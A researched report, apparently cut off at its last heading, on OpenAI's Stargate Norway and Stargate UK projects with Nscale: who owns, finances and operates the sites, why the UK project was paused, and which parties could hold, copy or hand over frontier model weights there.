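# Stargate UK, Stargate Norway and other European sites for American frontier AI: who controls the model weights

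## What the projects are and what it means to host a model's weights

In 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced plans to use data centres in Norway and Britain under the names Stargate Norway and Stargate UK. Its partner in both was Nscale, a British "neocloud", or company that mainly rents out GPUs, the processors (here mostly Nvidia's) used to train and run the largest AI models. One project now has a different main customer, and the other has stalled. As with any European site for an American frontier model, both still raise the question of who controls the copy of the model that runs there.

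The Norwegian site is Kvandal, outside Narvik in the far north. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described 230 MW of capacity with an ambition to add 290 MW, 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026, and OpenAI as "an initial offtaker", a customer that agrees to buy capacity from a project, often before it is built. The joint release of 31 July 2025 from Nscale (2025) committed about $1 billion to a first phase of only 20 MW. Microsoft became the large customer. In April Nscale (2026) announced more than 30,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs at Narvik for Microsoft in 2027, and OpenAI said, in ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, that it would get computing power in Norway through Microsoft. By then Nscale had absorbed its joint venture with Aker, the Norwegian industrial investor. In December 2026 Kvandal is a building site. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for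 utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reported that the contractor Hent had started work on three buildings totalling 100 MW and planned to finish in 2027. Vattenfall, which will supply the electricity, also expects operations to start in 2027, so by those dates no model is answering requests there yet.

The British plan was more tentative from the start. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) committed the company only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, across several sites. It named only one of them, Cobalt Park in north-east England. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, and it remains paused. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*, the company said it would move forward once regulation and energy costs allowed. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* put Cobalt Park's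 existing data-centre capacity at about 35 MW and found no planning applications or construction for more. Microsoft has left Nscale's other British project, at Loughton in Essex, as The Business Times' *Microsoft scraps UK data centre deal with Nscale, Telegraph says* reported in October.

### Weights and inference

A trained model is stored as a set of files containing numbers called weights, or parameters. Training them takes thousands of GPUs and a great deal of money, but they are as easy to copy as any other files of the same size. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model without the developer's consent or knowledge, and can retrain it to remove the refusals the developer built in.

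Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. The machine turns a request into lists of numbers, multiplies them by the weights in one layer after another, and calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and starts again. Because every fragment requires another pass through the weights, the GPUs can work fast enough only if the weights are already in their own memory. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one fragment, but successive fragments use different parts, so in practice the machines keep the whole set loaded.

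A site that answers requests has the model's weights in memory while it does so. Other parts of an AI service can be local even if the weights are elsewhere. For example, a provider can store a customer's conversations in Oslo, receive new requests on a server in London and pass them to a model in Texas. That arrangement is compatible with a promise of data residency (that stored data stays in a named country or region) but not with a promise of inference residency (that the processing also happens there).

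Neither launch announcement mentions weights, but the British one implied that they would be held in the UK. OpenAI wrote that its models would run "on local computing power in the UK" for uses where jurisdiction matters, and a model cannot do that if its weights are only in Virginia. The Norwegian release was less specific, offering Aker and Nscale, as OpenAI's customers, "local access to models".

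Weight custody means the practical and legal power to hold, copy, move, delete or hand over a copy of the weights. Someone can have the practical power without the legal power, or the reverse. An engineer may be able to copy a file that she has no right to copy, and a company that owns every right in a model may have no access to the machine that runs it. Encrypted weights are useless without the cryptographic key, and the key holder, the party that can release that key, may be a different company from the one that owns the disk.

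### Who can do what at each layer

The owner of the land and building, which at Narvik is Nscale, controls physical access to the site. It can lock a tenant out, admit the police or, at the extreme, remove a rack of servers. Owning the site does not give it the tenant's passwords, and if the tenant encrypted its disks, the owner could not run a model from any hardware it removed. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale’s US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026) describes a senior secured loan for a 108 MW data centre at Narvik. If the borrower defaults, the lenders can take over the pledged assets, which could include the building and perhaps the hardware in it, but not the tenant's encryption keys.

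Power and cooling give a cruder kind of control. Cutting the electricity stops inference at once and erases the working copy of the weights from GPU memory, but the stored copy survives on disk and nobody gains a copy. Power supply can also hold up a site before any machine arrives. *Power For A Promise* (The Legal 500, 2026) recounts that the local network operator at Loughton reportedly warned that adequate power might not come until the early to mid-2030s. At Narvik, a new company called Nordscale Operations will manage the data-centre facilities, according to a July notice from Nscale (2026). Nscale's Norwegian subsidiary owns 51% of it, and Nordkraft, which owns the regional grid, owns the other 49%. Unlike an electricity supplier, Nordscale's technicians will have physical access to the building that houses the racks. The notice puts them in charge of the facilities but does not mention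 administering servers.

The GPUs may belong to the site owner, the tenant or a leasing firm. Under a bare-metal rental, the tenant gets physical servers and installs its own software, so the owner normally has no account on the operating system. But the owner often keeps control of the management controller, a small separate computer inside each server that can switch the server off, restart it or replace its firmware (the code that runs before the operating system loads). A skilled insider could use the controller to tamper with a server so that it later leaks the data it holds. This is a serious risk, but it falls far short of being able to copy the weights on request.

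Custody of the weights usually depends on who runs the cluster software. This software joins thousands of GPUs into one system, assigns jobs, connects storage and, on shared machines, divides one server among several customers. The people who run it have administrator access, which lets them change, inspect or copy what runs on a machine. That is ordinarily enough to take the weights, because an administrator can read the file after the machine has decrypted it, or copy it out of memory. Confidential computing is a hardware protection meant to prevent this by hiding data in use from whoever runs the machine.

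The same company can therefore have custody or lack it, depending on which service it sells. Nscale's entry in the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/009* (2026) covers rental of data-centre facilities, colocation (housing a customer's own computers), server hosting, server administration and infrastructure as a service. Renting out a facility gives a company no reason to access the machines inside, but administering servers is hard to do without that access. The entry shows only what Nscale wants to be able to sell under its name, not which of these services Microsoft is buying at Narvik.

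A cloud tenant that rents bare metal, as Microsoft does here, runs the cluster software itself and has administrator access. It can load a model, copy it to another of its data centres or delete it. Its contract with the model's owner may forbid some of this but does not physically prevent copying. OpenAI's plan to reach Norwegian capacity through Microsoft could work in at least two ways. Microsoft might run OpenAI's models as part of its own cloud service, and would then ordinarily have a usable copy. Or OpenAI might rent machines from Microsoft and run the models with its own staff and keys, in which case Microsoft might not have a usable copy.

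The model owner decides whether to send the weights to a site, in what form, and who controls the encryption keys. It can revoke a key or withhold the next version. But once another party has an unencrypted copy, the owner has only legal remedies, because no remote command can reliably delete a file from someone else's disk.

Customers who only send requests receive answers and have no custody at any layer. Aker and Nscale's promised "local access" to OpenAI's models was access of this kind, although Nscale might have been able to do more as the site's operator.

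### How much room a model takes

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes that each one occupies. Take a model of one trillion parameters at one byte each:

$$10^{12} \times 1\ \text{byte} = 1\ \text{TB}$$

At two bytes per parameter, a common and more precise format, the figure doubles. At half a byte it halves.

Now take a rack. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, which Nscale is to supply to Microsoft in West Virginia, contains 72 Rubin GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE. With 288 GB of memory on each GPU:

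$$72 \times 288\ \text{GB} = 20{,}736\ \text{GB} \approx 20.7\ \text{TB}$$

The example model takes up about 5% of the rack's memory and would fit on four GPUs. The remaining memory holds the working data of conversations in progress, or more copies of the model to serve other users at the same time.

Moving the weights is quick as well. One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, so a 10 Gbit/s link carries it in a little over 13 minutes if nothing else uses the line, and a 100 Gbit/s link takes 80 seconds. If a site capped its outbound traffic at 10 Mbit/s, the same transfer would take more than nine days, long enough for someone to notice. Such caps are therefore worth asking about, though they don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a single disk.

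OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes of their closed frontier models, so the figure of a trillion parameters is illustrative and could be far off. The conclusion would still hold for a model ten times as big, which would take up about half of one rack at the same one byte per parameter.

One rack can hold a frontier model, so a site's megawatts are a poor guide to whether weights are there. The original Norwegian plan set 230 MW against 100,000 GPUs, or 2.3 kW for each GPU, including cooling and everything else. At that rate, a 72-GPU rack draws about 0.17 MW, less than a thousandth of the campus total. The 35 MW already at Cobalt Park could power about 210 such racks if the halls could deliver enough power and cooling to each one, which many older halls cannot. Megawatts indicate how many requests a site could serve. OpenAI's weights may be in a small hall and never be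 on a 230 MW campus that only trains models for Microsoft's customers. For the same reason, the pause of Stargate UK is no evidence that OpenAI's weights are absent from Britain.

### The questions in order, and what can answer them

An assessor has to answer seven questions to determine who has custody of the weights at a given site. The order matters because each answer narrows the possible answers to the next question.

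1. Who owns the site? A company register gives the legal owner and its directors, and a competition filing, where a merger required one, describes who gained control of what. Legal names need care. The 2025 release came from Nscale Global Holdings Ltd, which has an entry at Companies House, *NSCALE GLOBAL HOLDINGS LIMITED*, the British register. The company that is seeking a stock-market listing is Nscale Limited, and the majority owner of Nordscale is Nscale Norway AS. Sites need the same care. The Business Times mentions a "flagship" Nscale site in Norway with 6.4 MW of 30 MW running; neither the size nor the date fits Kvandal, so it is probably a different place.

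2. Who runs the building, and who runs the machines? Announcements and registers usually cover the building. The machines are harder, and often only a contract will do.

3. Who rents the capacity? The best public source is a prospectus, the registration statement (Form S-1) that a company files with the US securities regulator before listing its shares, because misstatements in it carry legal liability. Nscale (2026) announced its own filing on 18 September. Rijo (2026), in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months*, puts the contracts that tie Nscale to Microsoft and Anthropic at $103.4 billion. Press reports can lag or mislead: Fenstad still called OpenAI the customer at Narvik in September, five months after OpenAI had told ITPro that it would go through Microsoft. And the contract option in the headline of Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, was for a site in Texas;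 the article shows Narvik under construction, with Microsoft still involved.

4. Are the weights there? Service terms that promise inference in a named country are the most useful public evidence. An announcement can show that somebody intended it. Registers, competition filings and prospectuses seldom go into such detail.

5. Who holds the keys and the administrator access? Service terms and the security documents attached to them sometimes answer this for a cloud customer. For the relation between a neocloud and its tenant, an assessor will probably have to ask for the contract.

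6. What do the terms allow each party to do with a copy? Published service terms cover the customer's side. Companies that file a prospectus must also attach certain important contracts, often with passages blacked out.

7. Which laws apply? Here the document is the regulation itself, read against the earlier answers, since an order binds particular companies and people. Government policy is weaker evidence. Britain's Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, as The Legal 500 summarises it, asks "strategic" data centres to share information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre in return for help with grid connections. That is a condition of support, and it gives nobody a power to demand a model's weights.

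## Who owns and runs the Narvik site

Nscale has owned all of the Kvandal site since 27 March 2026, when Aker exchanged its half of the company that held the site for shares in Nscale. Documents written before then list a different owner and are out of date on this point.

### How the land passed from Aker to Nscale

Aker assembled the land. *Simplified notification of a concentration* (2025), a merger filing dated 10 August from Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale to the Norwegian Competition Authority, lists nine companies, including Kvandal, with sites in northern Norway that might suit data centres. Aker Narvik Holding owned these companies through 80% stakes in Powered Land and Aaktik Digital. Aker Narvik Holding's parent was Aker Horizons, a listed green energy investor controlled by Aker ASA. Kjell Inge Røkke controlled Aker ASA through his private holding company, TRG.

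This structure has since lost a layer. Aker merged the Aker Horizons subsidiary that held the investments into one of Aker's own companies, and in February Aker Horizons (2026) reported that it had no investments left and would propose its own liquidation. Kvandal has changed owners twice since Aker Horizons owned it, so documents that name Aker Horizons as the owner are out of date.

It is unclear from the filing what happened to the 20% of Powered Land and Aaktik Digital that Aker did not own. Aker later promised to put every site in its Narvik portfolio into the joint venture, which suggests that it expected to buy out the minority owners or bring them into the venture. The Norwegian land register entry for Kvandal would confirm who holds the title.

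Under the plan of 31 July 2025, Nscale and Aker would each own half of a joint venture that owned the site. The merger filing shows a more complicated structure than the press release did, with three entities: Aker Narvik DC DA, Aker Narvik GPU DA and Aker Narvik JV AS. A DA is a Norwegian partnership in which each partner is liable for a share of the debts, and an AS is a private limited company. The names suggest that the partners meant to hold the data-centre buildings in one partnership and the GPUs in another. Companies often separate the two because a building lasts for decades and a GPU for perhaps five years, so different lenders finance them on different terms.

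The two companies notified the authority of "joint control", which in merger law means each parent can block the venture's strategic decisions, such as its budget, business plan or choice of chief executive. Aker also told the authority that it had no data-centre business of its own. It contributed land and money, and depended on Nscale for expertise in running a data centre.

Aker paid for shares in Nscale's funding round with cash and part of the Narvik land. In a stock-exchange notice of 25 September, Aker (2025) valued this contribution at $285 million, for which it received 9.3% of Nscale. The land then went into the joint venture. On 13 October Aker (2025) announced that the joint-venture deal had closed. The venture was named Aker Nscale, with its head office at Fornebu, outside Oslo, and operational teams in Narvik. Kristian Røkke became its chief executive.

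The structure lasted less than six months. It had always allowed Aker to swap its half of the venture for Nscale shares when Nscale went public, and in March 2026 the two companies brought the swap forward. Under the terms Aker (2026) published on 9 March, Nscale would own 100% of the joint venture company "directly or through affiliates", the joint venture agreement would end, and Kristian Røkke would step back to an advisory role. Aker (2026) confirmed on 27 March that the swap was complete.

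When the agreement ended, Aker lost its veto over the site. Any influence it has now comes from its shares in the parent company and from its chief executive, Øyvind Eriksen, who is vice chair of Nscale's board. The phrase "through affiliates" does not specify which Nscale company holds the title to Kvandal, and Aker's notice does not mention the separate building and GPU partnerships. A tenant negotiating access or security terms would need details of both, because a promise from one Nscale company does not automatically bind another.

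### How much of Nscale Aker owns

Published figures for Aker's stake in Nscale range from 9.3% to 27.3%. They are consistent but use different dates and counting methods. A percentage of "share capital" counts only existing shares. A "fully diluted" percentage is lower because it also counts the shares Nscale would have to issue if holders of options and warrants used their rights to buy new shares.

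| Date | Event | Fully diluted | Share capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Aker pays in cash and land | 9.3% | not given |
| 27 March 2026 | Aker exchanges its half of Aker Nscale | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Expected later in 2026 | Nscale buys American Intelligence & Power Corporation | 22.7% | 25.8% |
| 22 July 2026 | US lobbying registration | 22.68%, method not stated | not given |

Aker put another $350 million in cash into Nscale in March. At that funding round's $14.6 billion valuation, the cash accounts for about 2.4 percentage points of the increase in Aker's stake. Most of the increase therefore came from Aker's half of the Narvik venture and from an earn-out, extra shares that Nscale had earlier promised on certain conditions.

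The July figure comes from FGS Global's *Lobbying Registration* (2026). FGS Global lobbies in Washington for Nscale Limited, and the form requires it to name any foreign entity that owns at least 20% of its client. It named only Aker DC Holdings AS, at 22.68%. After rounding, this matches the fully diluted figure Aker forecast in March, so it very probably reflects the American acquisition rather than a sale of shares by Aker.

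The table of principal shareholders in Nscale's prospectus should give a newer figure for Aker's stake. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia-Backed Cloud Platform Nscale Files For IPO* lists Aker among the holders of 5% or more in the September version but gives no percentage, so 22.68% remains the latest figure in public reports. The percentage in the prospectus may differ even if Aker has not traded any shares, because US rules use a third method, which counts the shares a holder owns plus those it could acquire within 60 days.

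The listing will reduce Aker's stake. Rijo found the share price still blank in November, so any figure for the reduction is a rough estimate. Asianet Newsable cites a Bloomberg report that Nscale wants to raise up to $3 billion, and ServerNews' *Nscale ввела в эксплуатацию два ЦОД и 25 тыс. ИИ-ускорителей* gives a likely valuation of $30 billion. If Nscale raises the full $3 billion and the valuation includes that money, new investors would own a tenth of the company. Aker's stake would fall from 25.8% of the share capital to about 23.2%, unless it bought some of the new shares.

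Nscale Limited gives a London address, and in a British company certain decisions, such as changing its constitution, need 75% of the votes cast, so a shareholder with more than 25% can block them alone. If each share carries one vote, Aker had just over 25% after the American acquisition and would have less than that after a listing on these terms, so it could lose this power.

Aker is Nscale's largest shareholder and has a senior seat on the board, but other investors hold about three quarters of the company. They include a trust linked to Nscale's founder, Josh Payne, and the investment firm Sandton Capital Partners. Nvidia, which supplies the GPUs, also has more than 5% through warrants. Norwegian journalists have overstated Aker's control relative to its shareholding. Fenstad called Nscale "Aker-owned" in September, and Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*,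 called it dominated by Røkke.

Even the largest of these shareholdings gives its owner no access to the machines. Aker could press Nscale's board to change a policy or replace a manager, and the board could then instruct Nscale's staff.

### Who builds the halls, manages them and owns the GPUs

Nscale designs the site and is responsible for building it, and the contractor Hent does the structural work. Fenstad's article gives two figures for Hent's contracts, 75 MW and 100 MW. The 75 MW figure covers the two buildings added by the new contracts, and the 100 MW figure also includes a 25 MW building that Hent already had an order for.

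Norway's energy regulator, NVE, also treats Nscale as the responsible developer. Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026) reported in September that NVE had warned Nscale of a coercive fine because, in NVE's view, the company had started building at Narvik without submitting a required analysis of how others could use the site's waste heat. The partners had promised in July 2025 to make that heat available to local businesses. The warning is evidence of who is responsible for the construction, but not of who will run the computers.

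The construction period also matters for security because builders can reach cable routes, plant rooms and door systems before any tenant has guards there. Infobae's *Cómo un remoto pueblo del Ártico se transformó en epicentro mundial* (2026), which retells a TIME magazine report, puts the expected peak workforce at 1,500. A company that plans to hold weights at Kvandal should therefore inspect the halls before installing anything and ask who kept the access records during construction.

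Nordscale Operations, Nscale's joint venture with Nordkraft, will manage the halls once they open. It is separate from Aker Nscale, the earlier joint venture, which owned the site until Nscale took it over. The announcement of Nordscale does not give it ownership of the land or the GPUs.

Nscale's 51% of Nordscale should let it decide ordinary matters, unless the shareholders' agreement gives Nordkraft a veto over some of them. Custody also depends on what Nordscale's technicians do for tenants. Data-centre technicians commonly replace failed disks and move cables for a tenant that has nobody on site, and a failed disk may still hold readable data. Neither Nscale's own notice nor Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* makes clear whether Nordscale's work includes handling tenants' hardware, so a tenant would need to ask about that and about who destroys the disks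 removed.

Nscale or one of its subsidiaries will very probably own the GPUs. ITPro reported that Microsoft is to rent them, and a rental leaves the title with Nscale unless a lender or leasing company holds it under a financing arrangement. If the planned GPU partnership survived the March exchange in some form, the partnership may be the legal owner.

At Narvik, Nordscale and Microsoft will each run part of the stack of energy, data centres, GPUs and software. Nscale routinely says in its releases that it gives customers control by "owning and operating the full stack", but this describes the range of what it sells rather than its role at Narvik.

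### What the lenders could take over

On 11 May, Nscale (2026) announced $790 million in financing for Narvik from ABN AMRO, DNB, Nordea, SEB and Eksfin, Norway's state export-finance agency. The announcement also mentions a second $790 million for a further 115 MW, as an "accordion", or option to enlarge the loan later. The lenders have not promised this money, so only half of the apparent total of $1.58 billion was available to Nscale in May. Nscale confusingly describes the uncommitted part as included in the committed financing, but The Next Web's *Nscale secures $790m financing for Narvik AI data centre* (2026) distinguishes the two.

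The borrower in a loan of this type is usually a company that exists to hold one project. Its lenders normally ask for a mortgage on the land and buildings, a charge over equipment and bank accounts, the right to collect the tenant's rent, and a pledge over the shares in the borrower. If the borrower defaults, for example by missing a payment or finishing the building too late, the lenders can stop paying out the loan, demand early repayment and collect the rent themselves. If that does not solve the problem, they can sell what they hold as security.

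Selling the shares is often more attractive than selling the building, because the borrower keeps its permits, grid connection and contracts, and only its parent changes. To make this possible, lenders often sign a separate agreement with the main tenant. The tenant agrees to warn them before ending its lease and to give them time to fix the problem. In return, it usually asks that any new owner respect the lease.

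For whoever is responsible for the model weights, a share sale like this is harder to handle than a repossession. Repossession shuts the machines down, and whoever removes them can do little with encrypted disks. After a share sale, the machines keep running with the weights in memory, and Nscale's place is taken by a company that neither the tenant nor the model's owner chose. If the borrower also owned the GPUs, the buyer would inherit Nscale's access to the management controllers. The tenant would want the right to reject certain buyers, or at least enough notice to move its workload and erase its disks.

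Nscale's announcement names the lenders and the amounts but does not disclose whether any of these rights exist at Narvik. It omits the collateral, the events that count as default and any right of the lenders to step in. Latham & Watkins describes the loan as "senior secured", which means that the lenders have security over some assets and rank ahead of other creditors, but the description does not identify those assets.

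The size of the loan gives a clue. Per megawatt, it comes to far less than the budget for the first phase announced in 2025:

$$\frac{\$790\ \text{million}}{108\ \text{MW}} \approx \$7.3\ \text{million per MW} \qquad \frac{\$1{,}000\ \text{million}}{20\ \text{MW}} = \$50\ \text{million per MW}$$

The loan probably doesn't cover the whole budget, since owners normally add their own money. But even if it covered only half, the total cost per megawatt would be less than a third of the 2025 figure. Most likely, the 2025 budget included GPUs and the 2026 loan pays for buildings, power and cooling. In that case, these lenders may have no claim on the GPUs, though another lender may. In the same announcement, Nscale mentions a $1.4 billion loan from February, to be drawn in instalments, but doesn't link it to a site or say what secures it.

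Norway's public land register records mortgages on land and buildings, and a separate public register records charges over movable property such as business equipment. A pledge of shares in an unlisted Norwegian company is harder to find, because the lender can make it effective by notifying the company, without a public entry. An assessor would have to ask Nscale or read the loan agreement to find out about such a pledge.

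The likelihood of a default depends more on the Narvik project than on Nscale as a whole. Nscale lost $1.02 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million, according to Asianet Newsable. A well-designed project loan partly shields the borrower from its parent's troubles, because Microsoft's rent goes first to the project's own lenders, but that protection begins only when Microsoft starts paying. Until then, the main risk is that Nscale finishes the site late or runs short of money to complete it. Eksfin, a Norwegian state agency, has a part in the loan and so could have a say in who takes over the site if Nscale fails.

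### What the partners promised and what exists

OpenAI and Nscale committed to less at launch than later summaries suggest. Both described the 100,000 GPUs as a target and gave no date for the 230 MW. Nscale added that Kvandal could grow tenfold from its first 20 MW "as customer contracts are secured", so most of the campus depended on customers who had not yet signed.

The $1 billion for that first phase is the two partners' combined commitment. Nscale wrote that "both parties have committed approximately USD 1 billion", which could mean $1 billion each, but it added in the same sentence that the sum included at least $250 million in equity "on a 100% basis", with equal contributions from the two partners. In a joint venture, a figure on a 100% basis covers the whole project, so each partner owed about $125 million in equity. The remaining $750 million or so had to come from elsewhere, presumably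 from loans.

Nscale probably had no GPUs running for a customer at Kvandal by November 2026, because the dates for Hent's buildings and Microsoft's rental are in 2027. A caption in Valle's June article also describes Stian Jenssen, the head of Nscale Scandinavia, standing on the plot where the first data centre is to be ready "next year". No published count of running GPUs confirms this.

ServerNews reports that Nscale's November prospectus counts 50,000 active GPUs across seven sites, up from 25,000 at five sites at the end of August, but the article doesn't say how many, if any, are at Narvik. Across the company, planned capacity far exceeds what is running. Asianet Newsable describes Nscale as "controlling over 10 gigawatts" of power capacity, whereas ServerNews describes the 10 GW as potential and puts active and contracted capacity together at 1.37 GW. The five sites running in August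 had a combined capacity of 55 MW.

The buildings under contract come to 100 MW, or 43% of the original 230 MW. The May financing divides the project in a similar way. Its committed part supports 108 MW, and the accordion would fund another 115 MW, for a total of 223 MW. Nscale therefore has not visibly abandoned the 230 MW plan, but roughly half of it depends on money that no bank had promised in May. OpenAI partly blamed energy costs for the pause in Britain, but they are a less plausible reason for the slower pace at Narvik, where Infobae reports that Nscale pays 3 to 4 US cents per unit of electricity against a European average of 10.

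Kvandal could house computing equipment before Hent hands over a finished hall. Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding* reports that Nscale bought Kontena, a maker of modular data centres, in 2024. Prefabricated units can arrive within months, while a fixed building takes two to three years. None has been reported at Kvandal, but a single rack can hold a frontier model, so even a small temporary unit there would reopen the question of whether weights are on the site.

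Nscale already uses modular units at Glomfjord, more than 200 km south-west of Kvandal, and reports about that site are the ones that could most easily be mistaken for evidence about Kvandal. The "flagship" in The Business Times is Glomfjord, since ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* gives the same figures for that site, 6.4 MW of 30 MW. The ServerNews article reports that the project is about six months behind schedule and cites slow construction, restrictions by the local authorities, a transformer fire in December 2025 and leaks in the cooling system. Computer Weekly had earlier written that Nscale "has 30MW of capacity" at Glomfjord and called the site operational, but at most part of it was.

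Confusing Glomfjord with Kvandal would distort judgements about custody as well as progress. Nscale and Aker told the competition authority that Glomfjord was built solely to offer GPUs as a service, meaning that customers rent processors over the internet and the provider installs and maintains them. Depending on the contract, Nscale's staff may have administrator access to such machines. Microsoft is to rent bare metal at Kvandal, so what Nscale's engineers can do at Glomfjord does not show what they will be able to do at Kvandal.

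## What Stargate UK was and who would have owned it

OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia launched Stargate UK on 16 September 2025 without naming a company that would own it. OpenAI had announced no rental agreement when it paused the project less than seven months later. An assessor can trace the owner of the Narvik site through merger filings and stock-exchange notices, but nothing comparable exists for Stargate UK.

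### What the announcement committed each company to

The three companies each published a release that day, timed to President Trump's state visit to Britain. OpenAI promised the least. It said it would "explore offtake", which means only discussing a purchase, and "up to 8,000 GPUs" sets a maximum but no minimum, so OpenAI could have ordered nothing and still kept its word. English courts generally do not enforce a bare agreement to negotiate, so Nscale would have had little basis to sue if OpenAI ordered nothing, unless the two had privately signed something firmer. It is also unclear whether the first quarter of 2026 was when the GPUs would be ready or only when OpenAI would hold the talks.

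NVIDIA (2025) was more definite, stating that Stargate UK would have Blackwell Ultra GPUs, then its newest, "operating in Nscale's U.K. data centers by 2026", and that it expected OpenAI to use them to serve its models, including GPT-5. This is the clearest public statement that a named OpenAI model would run on Stargate UK's machines, which would have required its weights to be there. But it is a supplier's expectation about a customer's plans. In its disclaimer, Nvidia includes expectations about "third party arrangements" among the statements that may turn out wrong, and says it has no duty to update them.

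Nscale's headline figure was an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain. The numbers further down the release from Nscale (2025) show how it reached that total:

$$23{,}040 + 31{,}000 + 4{,}600 = 58{,}640$$

The first number is Microsoft's planned order at Loughton, and the last is a deployment with DGX Cloud, Nvidia's own cloud service. The second, 31,000, is the most that OpenAI might have taken. More than half of the "commitment" was therefore GPUs that no customer had agreed to rent. Nscale used firmer language for Microsoft, writing that it had "entered a commitment" at Loughton and giving the chip model, number and delivery quarter, whereas for OpenAI it wrote only "explore".

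Nscale was to supply the British data-centre capacity and install the GPUs. Nvidia was to "provide access to" those GPUs, which could mean a sale, a lease or just a place in the delivery queue. OpenAI would provide its models and, if the talks succeeded, become a customer. None of the three said how much the project would cost. Nvidia's figure of up to £11 billion covers as many as 120,000 GPUs from several companies, including CoreWeave, another neocloud, and Nvidia did not say how much of it was for Stargate UK.

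Stargate UK was most likely a name for a set of rentals that the companies hoped to agree on. Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’* calls it a joint venture of the three companies, but the launch releases mention no shareholdings, capital or board. OpenAI's release uses the vaguer term "partnership", and Nscale's uses "overarching infrastructure platform".

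### Who owns Cobalt Park, and what Nscale would have been there

Cobalt Park is a business park in North Tyneside, near Newcastle. Stellium, the established data-centre operator there, rents out space for other companies' computers. None of the three releases mentions Stellium or any other landlord, and a data-centre operator does not necessarily own the land it uses. HM Land Registry's entries, which anyone can buy copies of for a few pounds, would show the freeholder and any registered lease. Leases of more than seven years have to be registered, so a lease of that length to Nscale should appear there.

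Nvidia's phrase "Nscale's U.K. data centers" suggests that Nscale would have owned the building, but that is far from certain. In its funding announcement nine days later, Nscale (2025) said its services run in "Nscale-owned and colocated data centres", so it is a tenant at some sites.

The timetable makes colocation the likelier arrangement for the first 8,000 GPUs, if they were meant for Cobalt Park at all. Six months is too short to put up a permanent building. The power needed also fits. For Loughton, Nscale planned 50 MW for 23,040 GPUs of the same generation, or about 2.17 kW each. At that rate:

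$$8{,}000 \times 2.17\ \text{kW} \approx 17\ \text{MW} \qquad 31{,}000 \times 2.17\ \text{kW} \approx 67\ \text{MW}$$

The first batch would have taken about half of the existing 35 MW at Cobalt Park, assuming the operator had that much free. The full 31,000 would have needed almost twice the existing capacity, which would have required new halls there or space elsewhere. Computer Weekly found no planning application for such halls and noted that most of the talk of expanding Cobalt Park was based on the OpenAI and Nscale plans themselves.

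Colocation would have added a landlord between OpenAI and the machines, so a security reviewer would have needed access terms from both the landlord and Nscale. It is unclear from the releases whether Nscale or OpenAI would have run the cluster software, and therefore who would have had administrator access.

### Why OpenAI paused the project

On 9 April 2026, OpenAI emailed Bloomberg and other outlets a statement about regulation and energy costs, in which it wrote that "we continue to explore Stargate UK". It had used the same verb in September, and the quarter in which it was to explore the first 8,000 GPUs had ended on 31 March. On the public record, OpenAI therefore broke no commitment. The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026) overstates the change when it says the company "had agreed to deploy" the project in the north-east.

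Energy is a credible reason, because British electricity is among the most expensive in Europe and the war with Iran was pushing prices higher. The International Monetary Fund had warned in March that Britain was particularly exposed because it relies on gas-fired power, The National reported.

Energy seems less likely to have been decisive. If 8,000 GPUs draw 17 MW all year, they use about 150 million kWh, so each extra 10 pence per kWh adds £15 million a year. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* puts the cost of the Loughton project at about £2 billion. If that includes its 23,040 GPUs, a proportional share for 8,000 would be roughly £700 million, or £140 million a year over five years. On these rough numbers, a price gap of 10 pence per kWh would raise the yearly cost by about a tenth. That is a good reason to put GPUs in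 Norway if they can go anywhere, but a weaker one if the customer needs them in Britain.

OpenAI did not specify which regulation it meant. Computer Weekly took it to be copyright. The government had at first intended to exempt AI training from copyright, but after a backlash from musicians and other artists it adopted an interim position in late March without that exemption. The pause came about two weeks later, which is consistent with Computer Weekly's interpretation. But the copyright dispute is about training, and Nvidia had described the British GPUs as being for running finished models. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory explanation "laughable" because developers face similar copyright issues elsewhere in Europe.

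Bill McCluggage, a senior government IT official until 2012, offered a different explanation. He told Computer Weekly that OpenAI was reducing its risks before a share listing and might also be pressing ministers for clearer support. He claimed no inside knowledge and based his argument on the timing and on general doubts about chip supply and the returns from AI.

More evidence supports Clement-Jones's suggestion that OpenAI's worldwide investment plans were overstretched. ITPro cited Bloomberg reports that in March OpenAI and Oracle had dropped the expansion of their flagship data centre in Abilene, Texas, after talks stalled over financing and capacity. In the same month, according to Data Centre Review, OpenAI reorganised its Stargate team to rent more servers from large cloud companies instead of building its own data centres. The reorganisation doesn't fully explain the British pause,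 because OpenAI would have been renting from Nscale anyway, but it matches what happened at Narvik, where OpenAI turned to Microsoft for capacity it had first meant to take from Nscale. OpenAI was also cutting back in places where British energy prices and copyright law don't matter, so it probably had reasons for the pause that were not specific to Britain.

### What the Guardian found at the site

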